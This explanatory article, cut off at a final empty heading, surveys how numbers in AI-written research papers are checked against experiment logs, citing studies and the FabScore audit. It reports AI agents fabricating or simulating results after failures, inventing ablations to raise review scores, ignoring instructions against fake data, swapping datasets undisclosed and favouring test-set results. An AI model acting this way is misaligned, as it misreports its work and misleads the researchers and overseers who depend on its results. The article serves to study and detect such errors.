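# Checking the Numbers in AI-Written Research Papers Against Experiment Logs

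## How a number gets from an experiment into a paper, and how it can be checked

An AI scientist system is software, built on language models, that plans experiments, runs them and writes a research paper about them with little or no human help. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such system to cover the whole path in machine learning, from idea to typeset manuscript. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce. In 2025, papers from such systems passed peer review at workshops of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, though the amount of human help varied (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025).

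Most findings in these papers are numbers, and some of the numbers differ from what the experiments produced. Anyone who has the run record, which is the set of files the software leaves behind, can find these differences. The run record consists of logs, code, configuration files, a transcript of what the language model did, and result files, which are machine-written files that hold the values an experiment produced. An auditor (a person, a program or another language model) takes one numerical claim at a time and looks for its support in that record. A numerical claim is a number together with what the paper says it measures. Both parts are needed because 87.3, for example, can only be right or wrong as a measure of something, such as the new method's percentage accuracy on the test images.

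### From script to table cell

Suppose an AI scientist system trains an image classifier and tests it on 8,000 images, and the classifier gets 6,987 of them right. The script divides 6,987 by 8,000 to get an accuracy of 0.873375, which appears as 87.3 in a table in the finished paper. In between, the number passes through a log, a result file and a set of notes, and a different kind of error can enter at each.

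Errors in the script are the worst, because every later stage correctly copies the wrong numbers they produce. If the images fail to download, the system may write code that generates mock data and continue with that. The script may also skip the measurement altogether. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) describes a paper submitted to a 2025 conference for AI-authored research whose evaluation script fixed a base success rate of 0.85 and drew random values to simulate the metric. The paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% and defined success as the share of episodes that reached the goal. Ordinary bugs do the same damage and arouse less suspicion. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, audited a run in which a script divided the errors of individual segments by the size of the whole sample. Every error figure in the report was wrong, but the script finished normally, with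 no warning. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found that both occasionally invented a synthetic dataset, or used only part of the one they had received, without disclosing it in the paper.

Next the script prints a log line, such as "test accuracy: 0.873375", and writes the same value to a result file under a key such as `test_acc`. The digits are unlikely to change at this step, but the labels are more likely to be mixed up, since these systems seldom run an experiment only once. The AI Scientist retried a failed experiment up to four times, and it could go through five rounds of planning a new experiment based on the last one. This can leave five values with the same key in five folders. A later run may also overwrite an earlier file, or a script may print a value that it never saves.

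The system then chooses which runs to write about. In both systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the internal scoring behind this choice had access to test-set results and favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. The test set should not be used for such choices because it stands in for unseen data. Choosing the best of many runs inflates the reported figure even when nobody alters the results. If the accuracy of otherwise identical runs varies around its mean with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of twenty will on average be about 0.9 points above that mean.

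AI systems often write the paper from a summary of the experiments. In The AI Scientist, a coding assistant called Aider received the results after each experiment, with an instruction to take notes in the style of a laboratory journal. Aider later used those notes and the figures to fill in a blank conference template, section by section. A system working from such a summary can easily take a number from the wrong run. If the notes in the invented case list 0.873 for the new method and 0.891 for a variant that the system abandoned, only a label distinguishes them. One of The AI Scientist's papers refers to some of its results as "Run 2", a name left over from the log.

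The last step is writing the number in a table, where 0.873375 can be rounded to 87.3 percent but not to 87.4. Lu and colleagues compared the main results table of one generated paper with its logs and found that the system had correctly rounded every long decimal to three places. But Yang and colleagues found a report with a sales total of 720.591 where the logged monthly values add up to 720.587. A model that drafts its table before the last run has finished may also enter 90.0 as a placeholder and never replace it. An early version of The AI Scientist's writing prompt told the model to always include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. When the system hadn't run any, it sometimes made up an entire table of them. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues instructed the model to include only results it had directly observed.

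A paper can report a number correctly but describe it wrongly. The same paper whose table matched its logs called a change from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement", on a measure where lower is better. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding and paraphrases that drift from the original meaning among the errors that appear when a model turns checked notes into prose. It also notes that each stage uses the output of the one before. So a result misread in the notes turns up in the abstract, the table and the conclusion, and the paper looks coherent because it repeats the same error throughout.

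### Kinds of mismatch

A reported number is a mismatch if the run record does not support it as described, and traceable if it does. The examples below are invented and continue the image classifier case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable number | A recorded result gives this value for the same experiment, metric and model, allowing for rounding | The table gives 87.3%, and the new method's result file holds 0.873375 |
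| Absent number | The value occurs nowhere in the run record | The table gives 91.6%, and no file holds anything that rounds to it |
| Misattributed number | A real recorded value, given for the wrong experiment, metric, model or run | The table gives 89.1% for the new method, and that value belongs to the abandoned variant |
| Simulated result | A hard-coded, random or mock-data value, presented as a measurement | The log holds 0.873 because a line of the script sets the accuracy to 0.873 |
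| Unverifiable claim | The available record neither supports nor contradicts the number | The paper gives 84.0% on a second dataset, and the whole folder for that experiment is missing |

Calling a number "absent" means that somebody looked for it and didn't find it. Calling it "fabricated" is a much stronger claim, that no work ever produced it. An absent number may be invented, but it may also come from an earlier publication or from a calculation whose result nobody saved. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) keep this distinction in *Beyond fabrication* when they sort claims by hand. Their labels include "traceable", "wrong source" and "not found", and they state that "not found" is not a finding of fabrication.

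Yang and colleagues first classed one report in their collection as defective because it gave a confidence interval, 0.9965 to 0.9985, that appeared in no log. But the report explained where the interval came from. The log recorded 25 errors in 10,000 test cases, and applying the standard normal approximation to those counts gives that interval. They reclassified the report as clean, though its folder name still contains the word "FabricatedCI".

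Other researchers use "fabrication" far more broadly. Chen and colleagues apply it to any discrepancy between the method in the paper and the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. Their definition includes an incorrectly implemented formula, even if nothing was invented. Their counts of fabrications therefore can't be compared directly with counts of absent numbers.

Best-of-many selection doesn't fit neatly into the table. If a paper reports the best of twenty runs as the average, the number is misattributed. If it reports the best run's accuracy without mentioning the other nineteen runs, the number is fully traceable, and the fault is the omission.

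### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask whether a number is possible given the rest of the paper, whether it appears in the run record, and whether it belongs to the result that the paper describes. Each question is harder to answer than the one before and needs different evidence.

Checks of whether a reported number is possible are older than AI scientist systems and come mainly from psychology. Many psychology papers report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mostly on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Anyone can recompute the p-value from the other two numbers. The program statcheck does this in bulk. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with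 the printed one.

Statcheck allows for rounding. For example, a paper might report t = 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < .05. Recomputing from 2.0 gives p = .055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded t could be as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles. It found results it could read in 16,695 of them, 258,105 results in total. About half of those 16,695 articles contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. In one in eight, the discrepancy was large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, statcheck found only 67.5% of the results, and many of those it missed were in tables. This seriously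 limits its use on machine-learning papers, which report most of their numbers in tables.

GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, checks a reported mean using only the mean and the sample size. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) starts from the fact that whole-number answers add up to a whole number. Suppose 28 people each answer a question on a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the true total would have to be 145 or 146. But 145 / 28 rounds to 5.18 and 146 / 28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of answers from 28 people has a mean of 5.19.

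Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles and could apply the GRIM test to 71. Of those, 36 reported at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in every case. So a failed GRIM test is good evidence of a mistake if its assumptions hold. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the observations must be whole numbers and the sample size must be known.

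Passing the GRIM test means much less than failing it. For means reported to two decimal places, the test catches fewer errors as the sample approaches 100, and with 75 participants it would miss three out of four mistyped means. GRIM also works on accuracy figures, since accuracy is a count divided by a total. On a test set of 200 images, an accuracy of 87.3% is impossible, because 174 correct answers give 87.0% and 175 give 87.5%. On the 8,000 images in the invented case, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so GRIM can't detect any errors.

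Neither tool could check a paper against the study's outputs, because journals published the article and the researchers kept the data. Nuijten and colleagues note that even when a check finds an error, without raw data it is often impossible to tell whether the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value is wrong. Similarly, a failed GRIM test does not show what the true mean is. With AI scientist systems, the outputs are often available. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the causes of 206 claims in which the reported result was wrong. In 85.9%, the number conflicted with stored logs or other files from the run; only 2.9% were mathematically impossible. The tool that found these claims reads logs, so the sample favours conflicts with logs, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. One of the 206 claims gave a figure of about 10 percentage points, which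 does not look impossible, but the result file held 2.2.

To check whether a number appears in the record, a program collects every value in the result files and looks for one that rounds to the printed figure, after converting units so that 0.873375 can match 87.3%. But a run record may hold thousands of values, so short numbers can match by accident. One submission that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a component that compresses data. That value occurred 24 times in the files, and the best match was a configuration setting.

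An auditor therefore has to check whether the number belongs to the result in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a fidelity of 0.9992 credited to a proposed method when it came from the baseline run. Another paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources a quantum-computing operation needs, but the only 1.57 in the files was a timing in seconds. Both numbers are possible values and appear in the files, so to catch these errors an auditor has to compare the sentence or table heading around the number with the file name, key or log line around the recorded value. A person can do this by reading, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues also automated it with a rule-based checker.

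A number can pass all of these checks and still be worthless. If a script hard-codes an accuracy of 0.873, its log will contain 0.873 for the right model and the right metric. If a script divides the errors by the wrong sample size, its log will contain that result too. Only someone who reads the code or runs a corrected version will notice.

### Precision and recall

Auditors make mistakes, which precision and recall measure. Precision is the share of an auditor's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the mismatches that it finds. Suppose a paper has 50 numbers, of which 40 are traceable and 10 are mismatches. If an auditor flags 8 numbers as mismatches and is right about 6, its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

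Precision takes much less work to measure than recall. Chen and colleagues had six researchers review everything their tool flagged in 30 papers, and the reviewers confirmed 142 of 144 items, a precision of 98.6%. They did not measure recall because it would have taken too much labour to find every mismatch in those papers by hand. The tool could therefore still have missed most of the mismatches.

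Precision and recall mean different things depending on whether an auditor flags bad numbers or certifies good ones. Suppose a second auditor certifies 20 of the 50 numbers as traceable and is right about 19. Its precision is 95%, well above the 80% that an auditor would score by certifying everything. Its recall is only 19 out of 40. A reader who assumed that the 30 uncertified numbers were all false would be wrong about the 21 that are traceable.

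## Cases found by reading papers and run records by hand

Several research groups have compared a handful of AI-written papers with the code, logs and result files behind them. The work is slow, so the samples are small, ranging from two papers to twenty runs per system. Tracing a single number back through the files can show how an error came about. Estimating how common such errors are requires an audit of many papers. These samples can't provide that estimate because they weren't random. The researchers chose the topics, and in one study they also chose the best papers from a larger batch.

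Most of the cases date from 2025 and involve models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cases are good evidence of what can go wrong, but their failure rates don't apply to current systems.

### Wrong numbers in finished papers

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested The AI Scientist by giving it a small program that predicts how people will rate films and asking for ways to make such programs use less energy. The system used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It worked on twelve ideas, two of which came from the researchers. It couldn't get the code to run for five, and it wrote a paper of six to eight pages about each of the other seven.

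Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The errors affected both performance results and hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Four papers, not necessarily the same ones, had structural faults, including missing figures, repeated material and a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here". A placeholder number in a table is harder to notice than placeholder text because it looks like any other result.

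Beel and colleagues do not explain how they compared the numbers with the experiments, and they don't print the wrong values beside the right ones. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the numbers were absent from the run record and how many belonged to a different run. The sample is also small, at seven papers. Even if they were a random draw from everything the system could write, the 95% confidence interval for the share with wrong numbers would run from about 18% to 90%.

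Beel and colleagues describe two experiments in more detail, and a search for matching numbers would probably have missed the problems in both. One tried to save energy in cross-validation by adjusting the number of parts the data is split into. Cross-validation trains the model once for each part, testing it each time on the part left out of the training. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time. It also never reran the ordinary method for comparison. The results made the new variant look better than the ordinary method, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because by design it can only save energy.

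The other paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient partly because it trained in 115 seconds instead of 116, although it used more memory. Both times may match the log exactly. The mistake is treating a one-second difference as a finding without testing whether it was more than chance.

The AI Scientist also includes an automatic reviewer, which reads only the text of a paper. It recommended rejecting all seven papers, often because they used a single small dataset, but it did not flag the flawed results.

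### Simulated results after a failed experiment

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) show more clearly how invented results arise. They collected 201 research tasks from workshops at the main machine-learning conferences and, to keep the work manageable, picked ten by hand for the experiments. All ten came from ICLR 2025 workshops, and most were about trustworthy AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, planned and ran the experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten tasks, the results it reported were based on synthetic or placeholder data, which is the source of the "80% of the cases" in the paper's abstract.

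Two language models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, first read the code and logs and flagged invalid results. The researchers then examined the agent's execution traces to find out what had happened. The two models often disagreed, so the traces are better evidence than the count of eight. When the models scored papers from two AI scientist systems for soundness on a ten-point scale, Google's model gave The AI Scientist v2 an average of 5.0 and MLR-Agent, a system built for the study, 2.0. Anthropic's model gave them 2.4 and 5.6.

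In the case that Chen, Xiong and colleagues describe, a paper reported values of R², a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data. A human reviewer thought the values unrealistic, and the language-model judges called the results invalid after inspecting the code. The logs showed that the agent had tried to run the real experiment, failed, and then written code that generated simulated results. The researchers found that the agent often did this, instead of stopping or reporting the failure, after a program crashed or it couldn't resolve a missing software dependency.

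The researchers had forbidden this in their prompt, which included the line "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." But they also asked for a script that ran without errors, figures and tables of the main results, and a comparison with other methods. They did not say what to deliver if the experiment couldn't be run. An agent that couldn't run it could still meet all the other demands by simulating the results. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suspect that Claude Code has learned to put complete-looking output ahead of valid output. They did not test this, for example by checking whether the agent simulated less when given an explicit way to report failure.

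In an appendix, they examined finished papers that The AI Scientist v2 and MLR-Agent had written on the same ten tasks. Both systems used OpenAI's o4-mini, with Claude Code running the experiments for MLR-Agent. The language-model judges looked for four kinds of error:

- faked experimental results, meaning fabricated values or experiments that never took place
- methods that the paper describes but the code does not implement
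- incorrect or nonexistent citations
- mathematical errors

Human annotators then checked the evidence for each flag. Faked results and unimplemented methods each appeared in more than half of the ten tasks for both systems, and in almost all of the papers by The AI Scientist v2. The true figures could be higher, because the annotators worked from the judges' flags and so could remove false alarms but were unlikely to find anything the judges had missed.

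Human reviewers who worked mainly from the papers caught some of the invented results through common sense. One objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, not the 0.65 the paper reported. The judges, which also had the code and logs, found more of the invented results.

An agent may also replace the data when nothing has failed. Luo and colleagues could detect some of these replacements from the reported accuracy alone, because they knew the highest accuracy to expect on their task. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Then they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. Even a perfect classifier would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. They ran each of their two systems twenty times.

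The AI Scientist v2 used part of the data, or made its own, in five of the twenty runs. Three of these reported an accuracy of 100%, one reported 97.48%, and one reported 80.30%, just above its ceiling of 80%. Some of the papers did not mention the change of data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. One run tested on a subset and reported 71% against a ceiling of 70%. The other reported 66% on a made-up dataset, which did not look suspicious because it was below the ceiling. According to the logs, the systems replaced the data to speed up training or prototyping. The experiment was designed to detect training on the test data, which neither system had done.

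### Experiments that nobody ran

Agents have also described experiments for which there was no code. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) found examples in papers by their own system. The system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes about it. It ran its experiments with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave it three papers, two on detecting images that belong to none of the classes a model is meant to recognise and one on detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

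The system wrote six papers for each starting point, eighteen in all. One researcher, who knew the original paper well, read the six along with their code and results and picked the best. The team then compared the three chosen papers with their code and experimental results.

Two of the three papers described additional experiments that the system had never run. Miyai and colleagues note that such invented experiments tend to appear in ablations and further analysis, which readers check less closely than the main results. The third paper described a processing step that the code included only as an option and the experiments never used. All three papers also described things in their figures that the figures did not show.

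The other fifteen papers were probably worse, since the researchers had picked the best of the six from each starting point. For one starting point, an automatic reviewer had scored two of the rejected papers higher than the chosen one. When the researchers read those two, they found more invented numbers and claims.

The system had instructions against all this, but the invented experiments still ended up in the papers. The researchers gave the writing agent a file that included the instruction "Do not hallucinate new citations or any results not in the logs." In each of three rounds of revision, the agent also compared its draft with the code and with summaries of the results, listed any inconsistencies and revised the text. However, the prompt for these checks also asked the agent not to flag claims as overstated and to suggest ways of making them more compelling.

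During development, Miyai and colleagues found that feedback was one cause of invented results. When an automatic reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's review score went up. The reviewer couldn't detect this because it had no access to the result files. To prevent it, the researchers explicitly banned invented data and gave the agent a structured summary of every experiment, with its settings and results. The summary was particularly important because, even with the ban, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information to write from.

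Lu and colleagues' remedy for invented ablations was also an instruction. In both Jr. AI Scientist and MLR-Bench, the agent had such an instruction and broke it, which casts some doubt on the remedy. In each case, the agent was under pressure to supply a result it did not have.

Miyai and colleagues also found an error that comparing a paper with its log would not reveal. In the image experiments, the method has to tell images of known classes from images of unknown classes. The standard test code loads the two kinds separately, so each batch contains only one kind. The coding agent often wrote methods that adjusted the scores using statistics of the whole batch. Those statistics depended on whether the batch's images were known or unknown, which the method was supposed to determine. This improved the measured performance, and the log would have recorded the improvement accurately. Miyai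 and colleagues say an expert in the field would see the mistake at once, and they expect such errors to continue even as coding agents get better.

### Choosing which results to report

Luo and colleagues measured how much test-set results influenced the two systems' choice of experiments. They collected 20 research projects per system and took five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test set would make the same choices as before.

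Each system made 200 choices with the original results and 200 with the reversed ones:

| System | Experiment chosen | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
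| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. This is strong evidence about how the systems choose, because only the test results had changed. It doesn't show how much the choice inflated the numbers in any finished paper, which would depend on how many experiments the system ran and how much their results varied.

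In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found no sign that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 was picking the accuracy measure that made it look best. They offered each system two equally valid measures and corrupted the test labels so that one would come out lower. When they listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all twenty runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. When they listed the other first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither and substituted measures of its own.

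The AI Scientist v2 favored easy benchmarks when it could see earlier results. Luo and colleagues asked it to pick four datasets out of twenty, without telling it that they had sorted them into five levels of difficulty. When it could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty.

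Someone who reads only the paper can see which datasets and measures the system used, but not which ones it passed over. The logs and code can show these, and a language-model auditor in the same study did much better with them than with the paper alone.

### Two projects from 2026

Newer models produced a much cleaner record in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has shifted away from what a model expects. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and additional computing time for each project.

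Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them. In the personas project, the agent compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the other project, a replication briefly seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The agents also supplied code for reproducing every result.

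The main agent in each project delegated some of its work to subagents and had instructions to double-check what they did. The researchers found five instances in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results during a run. The main agent caught all five, and none reached a final draft. Comparing only the finished papers with the results would not have revealed them.

The researchers repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent framework. That agent also stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. Despite the careful reporting, the graders rejected both original papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized small or hand-picked datasets and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

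The newer models may not be the only reason for the difference from 2025, because the conditions also changed. A full paper in MLR-Bench cost between $1.15 and $2.40 on average, while these agents could spend thousands of dollars. They also solved nearly all of their technical problems, so they seldom faced the kind of unsolved problem that led Claude Code to simulate results in 2025. They were told to double-check their subagents' work, and doing so caught errors that might otherwise have reached the papers. No study has given the old and new models the same tasks and budget and compared their papers with the run records.

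Two clean papers are also weak evidence of a low misreporting rate. A system that misreported something in half of its papers would produce two clean ones in a row a quarter of the time. Outsiders could initially check only one of the two projects, because the human paper behind the other was still unpublished and Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs.

Their conclusion also doesn't rule out selective reporting. One of the graders, David Africa, wrote that the results in the personas paper "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Some of the study's own collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, or earning a good score without doing the intended work. InnovationEval (Owen, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found clearer cases elsewhere, in which best-of-many results came with little or no disclosure.

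## Audits of many papers by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, search them and run commands. Tracing a number from a paper to a log consists mostly of these steps, and an agent can repeat them for thousands of numbers. Chen and colleagues presented FabScore at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML and used it to audit 144 AI-written papers. The organisers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-authored research, also had a coding agent audit the code behind submissions and published its reports.

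A language model makes almost all the judgements in these audits, so the failure rates they give are only as good as the auditor.

### How FabScore reaches a verdict

FabScore takes a paper and its code, and its agent first lists the claims to check. It collects every number in the tables, with its row and column headings, and every numerical result in the text of the results section that isn't already in a table. Each figure also counts as one claim. The agent skips the abstract, the conclusion, captions, settings such as the batch size, and statements without a number, such as "significant improvement". One paper with a large table can supply more claims than several papers with small tables.

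The agent next does a static analysis, reading the paper and the code without running anything. It looks for contradictions, such as a script that loads a different dataset from the one in the paper, or a logged value that differs from the reported one. It may also find enough support to verify a claim. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind the plot, because somebody could have added the finished image by hand.

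If reading doesn't settle a claim but running the code might, the agent runs the code. Each of these claims is checked in a separate session, in which the agent is told to run the smallest useful command and to reuse earlier outputs only if they clearly belong to the claim. When a result file is missing, the agent must first try to regenerate it with the paper's own code. The agent must not change the source files.

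Every claim ends up with one of six verdicts:

- verified: the code, the stored results or a new run supports the claim
- data fabrication: the code uses different data from the data in the paper
- experiment fabrication: the code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper
- result fabrication: the data and procedure match, but the code produces a different value
- no code files: the folder holds no code for this claim
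- insufficient evidence: some relevant code exists, but not enough to decide

Chen and colleagues treat "no code files" and "insufficient evidence" as unverifiable. Under their rules, the agent can report a fabrication only when visible code or output contradicts the paper.

FabScore gives each claim only one label, even if the claim has several faults. Data fabrication takes priority over experiment fabrication, which takes priority over result fabrication, so the label marks the earliest point where the work went wrong. Suppose the script for the invented image classifier replaces the test images with mock data and hard-codes an accuracy of 0.873, and the paper reports 91.6%. The data, the procedure and the reported value are all wrong, but the claim is labeled only as data fabrication.

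The result label also covers real values reported for the wrong model. The agent's instructions call such a mix-up "deliberate", although no one can tell from a result file whether it was intentional.

### Rates by source

The 144 papers came from four sources. Thirty were written by The AI Scientist, using models from 2024, thirty by MLR-Agent, the system from MLR-Bench, and thirty by FARS, a multi-agent system from 2026. The remaining 54 were Agents4Science submissions, which had human co-authors. These were all 27 accepted papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

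| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Flagged as fabricated | Papers with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
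| All | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on the mix of papers. The 27 rejected submissions supplied a fifth of the claims but half of the flags, and without them the rate would be about 13%. Flags also cluster within papers, because one bad script can cause errors throughout a table. Half of MLR-Agent's papers had no flags, even though FabScore flagged half of the system's claims. The 6,978 claims therefore provide much less information than 6,978 independent observations would.

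The table's flag rate for accepted submissions is misleadingly low. FabScore flagged only 11.7% of their claims, a slightly lower share than for The AI Scientist's papers, but couldn't settle 68.5%. Among the claims it did settle, it flagged 37% in accepted submissions, 64% in rejected ones and 14% in The AI Scientist's papers. These rates could also mislead, since the claims without usable code may differ from the rest. Still, acceptance didn't guarantee sound numbers, as 16 of the 27 accepted papers had at least one flagged claim.

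FARS did far better than the others, with about five flagged claims in three papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that its more advanced models and multi-agent design may explain this, and that The AI Scientist had no data fabrications because it worked with fixed datasets and code templates. Both explanations are plausible, but the audit can't test either because the systems differ in several ways. The gap shows that the high rates for the older systems are a poor guide to the rates for newer ones.

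### What was wrong with the flagged claims

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also did the audit, sort the flagged claims by cause. The model used the auditor's written explanations without going back to the code, so the shares are approximate. Each count below is the share multiplied by the number of claims with that label. A few claims fit none of the listed causes.

| Label | Reason | Share of label | Claims |
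|---|---|---|---|
| Data (99 claims) | Mock data in place of the real data in the paper | 64.6% | 64 |
| | Nonexistent or wrong dataset name | 21.2% | 21 |
| | Data values in the paper conflict with the data files | 14.1% | 14 |
| Experiment (1,174 claims) | Simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment | 44.6% | 524 |
| | Wrong formula or metric | 24.0% | 282 |
| | Steps or logic that differ from the paper | 18.8% | 221 |
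| | Unavailable model or dataset | 3.8% | 45 |
| | Software bug | 3.5% | 41 |
| Result (206 claims) | Conflict with stored logs or other files | 85.9% | 177 |
| | Conflict with a new run of the code | 10.2% | 21 |
| | Mathematically impossible value | 2.9% | 6 |

Submission 307 to Agents4Science is an example of data fabrication. The paper claimed that its method of finding anomalies in changing networks achieved a 15–30% relative improvement in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over other methods on real datasets. The code never compared the methods on a real dataset. It contained a hard-coded list of scores starting with 0.85, and a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". The hard-coded scores would also qualify the claim as experiment fabrication, but the priority order classifies it as data fabrication.

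The main example of experiment fabrication is submission 220, whose script drew its success rate at random around a fixed 0.85. The ± 4.5 in the reported 85.5 ± 4.5% came from a random-number generator, though readers would take it as variation between real trials.

The example of result fabrication comes from a FARS paper. In a claim about the true positive rate, the share of real positives that a method detects, the paper gave a figure of about 10 percentage points, but the result file held 2.2. No other result file supported a figure near 10 for any method in the comparison, so the value was not copied from the wrong row.

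The 21.2% figure is too high to use as the rate at which papers contradict their own logs, because it also counts other problems. About 177 claims conflict with stored logs and files, which is 12% of the flagged claims and 2.5% of all claims. Another 588, or 8.4% of all claims, involve simulated, hard-coded or mock values. Wrong formulas, wrong logic and bugs account for 544, and many of these could be ordinary programming errors, which make the reported numbers wrong but can happen without anyone inventing results.

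The 2.5% is probably too low, partly because of the priority order. A claim that contradicts the log isn't included in this count if its data or procedure is also wrong. FabScore gave 1,273 claims a data or experiment label, and nobody has counted how many of those also conflict with a stored result. If one in ten did, the number of log conflicts would rise from 177 to about 304, or 4.4% of all claims. There may be more conflicts among the unverifiable claims, which couldn't be checked because logs were missing.

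### How reliable the flags are

Chen and colleagues tested FabScore with two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), on the same 30 papers. Two of their six human experts judged each flag independently and then agreed on a verdict.

The experts confirmed 142 of Claude Code's 144 flags, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of Codex's 337, or 80.1%. In 54 of its 67 false alarms, Codex called a claim an experiment fabrication when the experts thought there was too little evidence to decide. FabScore's instructions forbid using that label when the evidence is insufficient. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because they considered precision critical when the charge is fabrication.

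The experts saw each claim with the agent's verdict and explanation, and it is easier to agree that a claim is wrong when given reasons than to reach that conclusion from the files alone. This may have raised both precision figures somewhat, but it can't explain the gap between the agents.

Recall is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues didn't measure it, but their results imply a rough upper limit. Experts confirmed 270 of Codex's flags, so the 30 papers must contain at least 270 real cases. Claude Code found 142, so if the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, its recall was at most 53%, and any case that both agents missed would lower it further. The 21.2% may well be an underestimate, even by FabScore's broad definition of fabrication.

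The experts also didn't review the claims that FabScore had verified. This matters most for FARS, where FabScore verified 97.9% of claims. Its low rate could reflect careful reporting, errors that Claude Code overlooked, or both.

Claude Code's labels for the type of fabrication were less accurate than its flags. The experts disagreed with the label in 23 of its 142 confirmed cases. In 18 of these, the agent had chosen "result" and the experts chose "experiment". Chen and colleagues think the agent tended to stop once it found a conflict between the paper and the log, without examining the code more deeply. If it had applied the priority order correctly, even fewer log conflicts would have been labeled "result", though the conflicts would still have existed.

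### What AI reviewers missed

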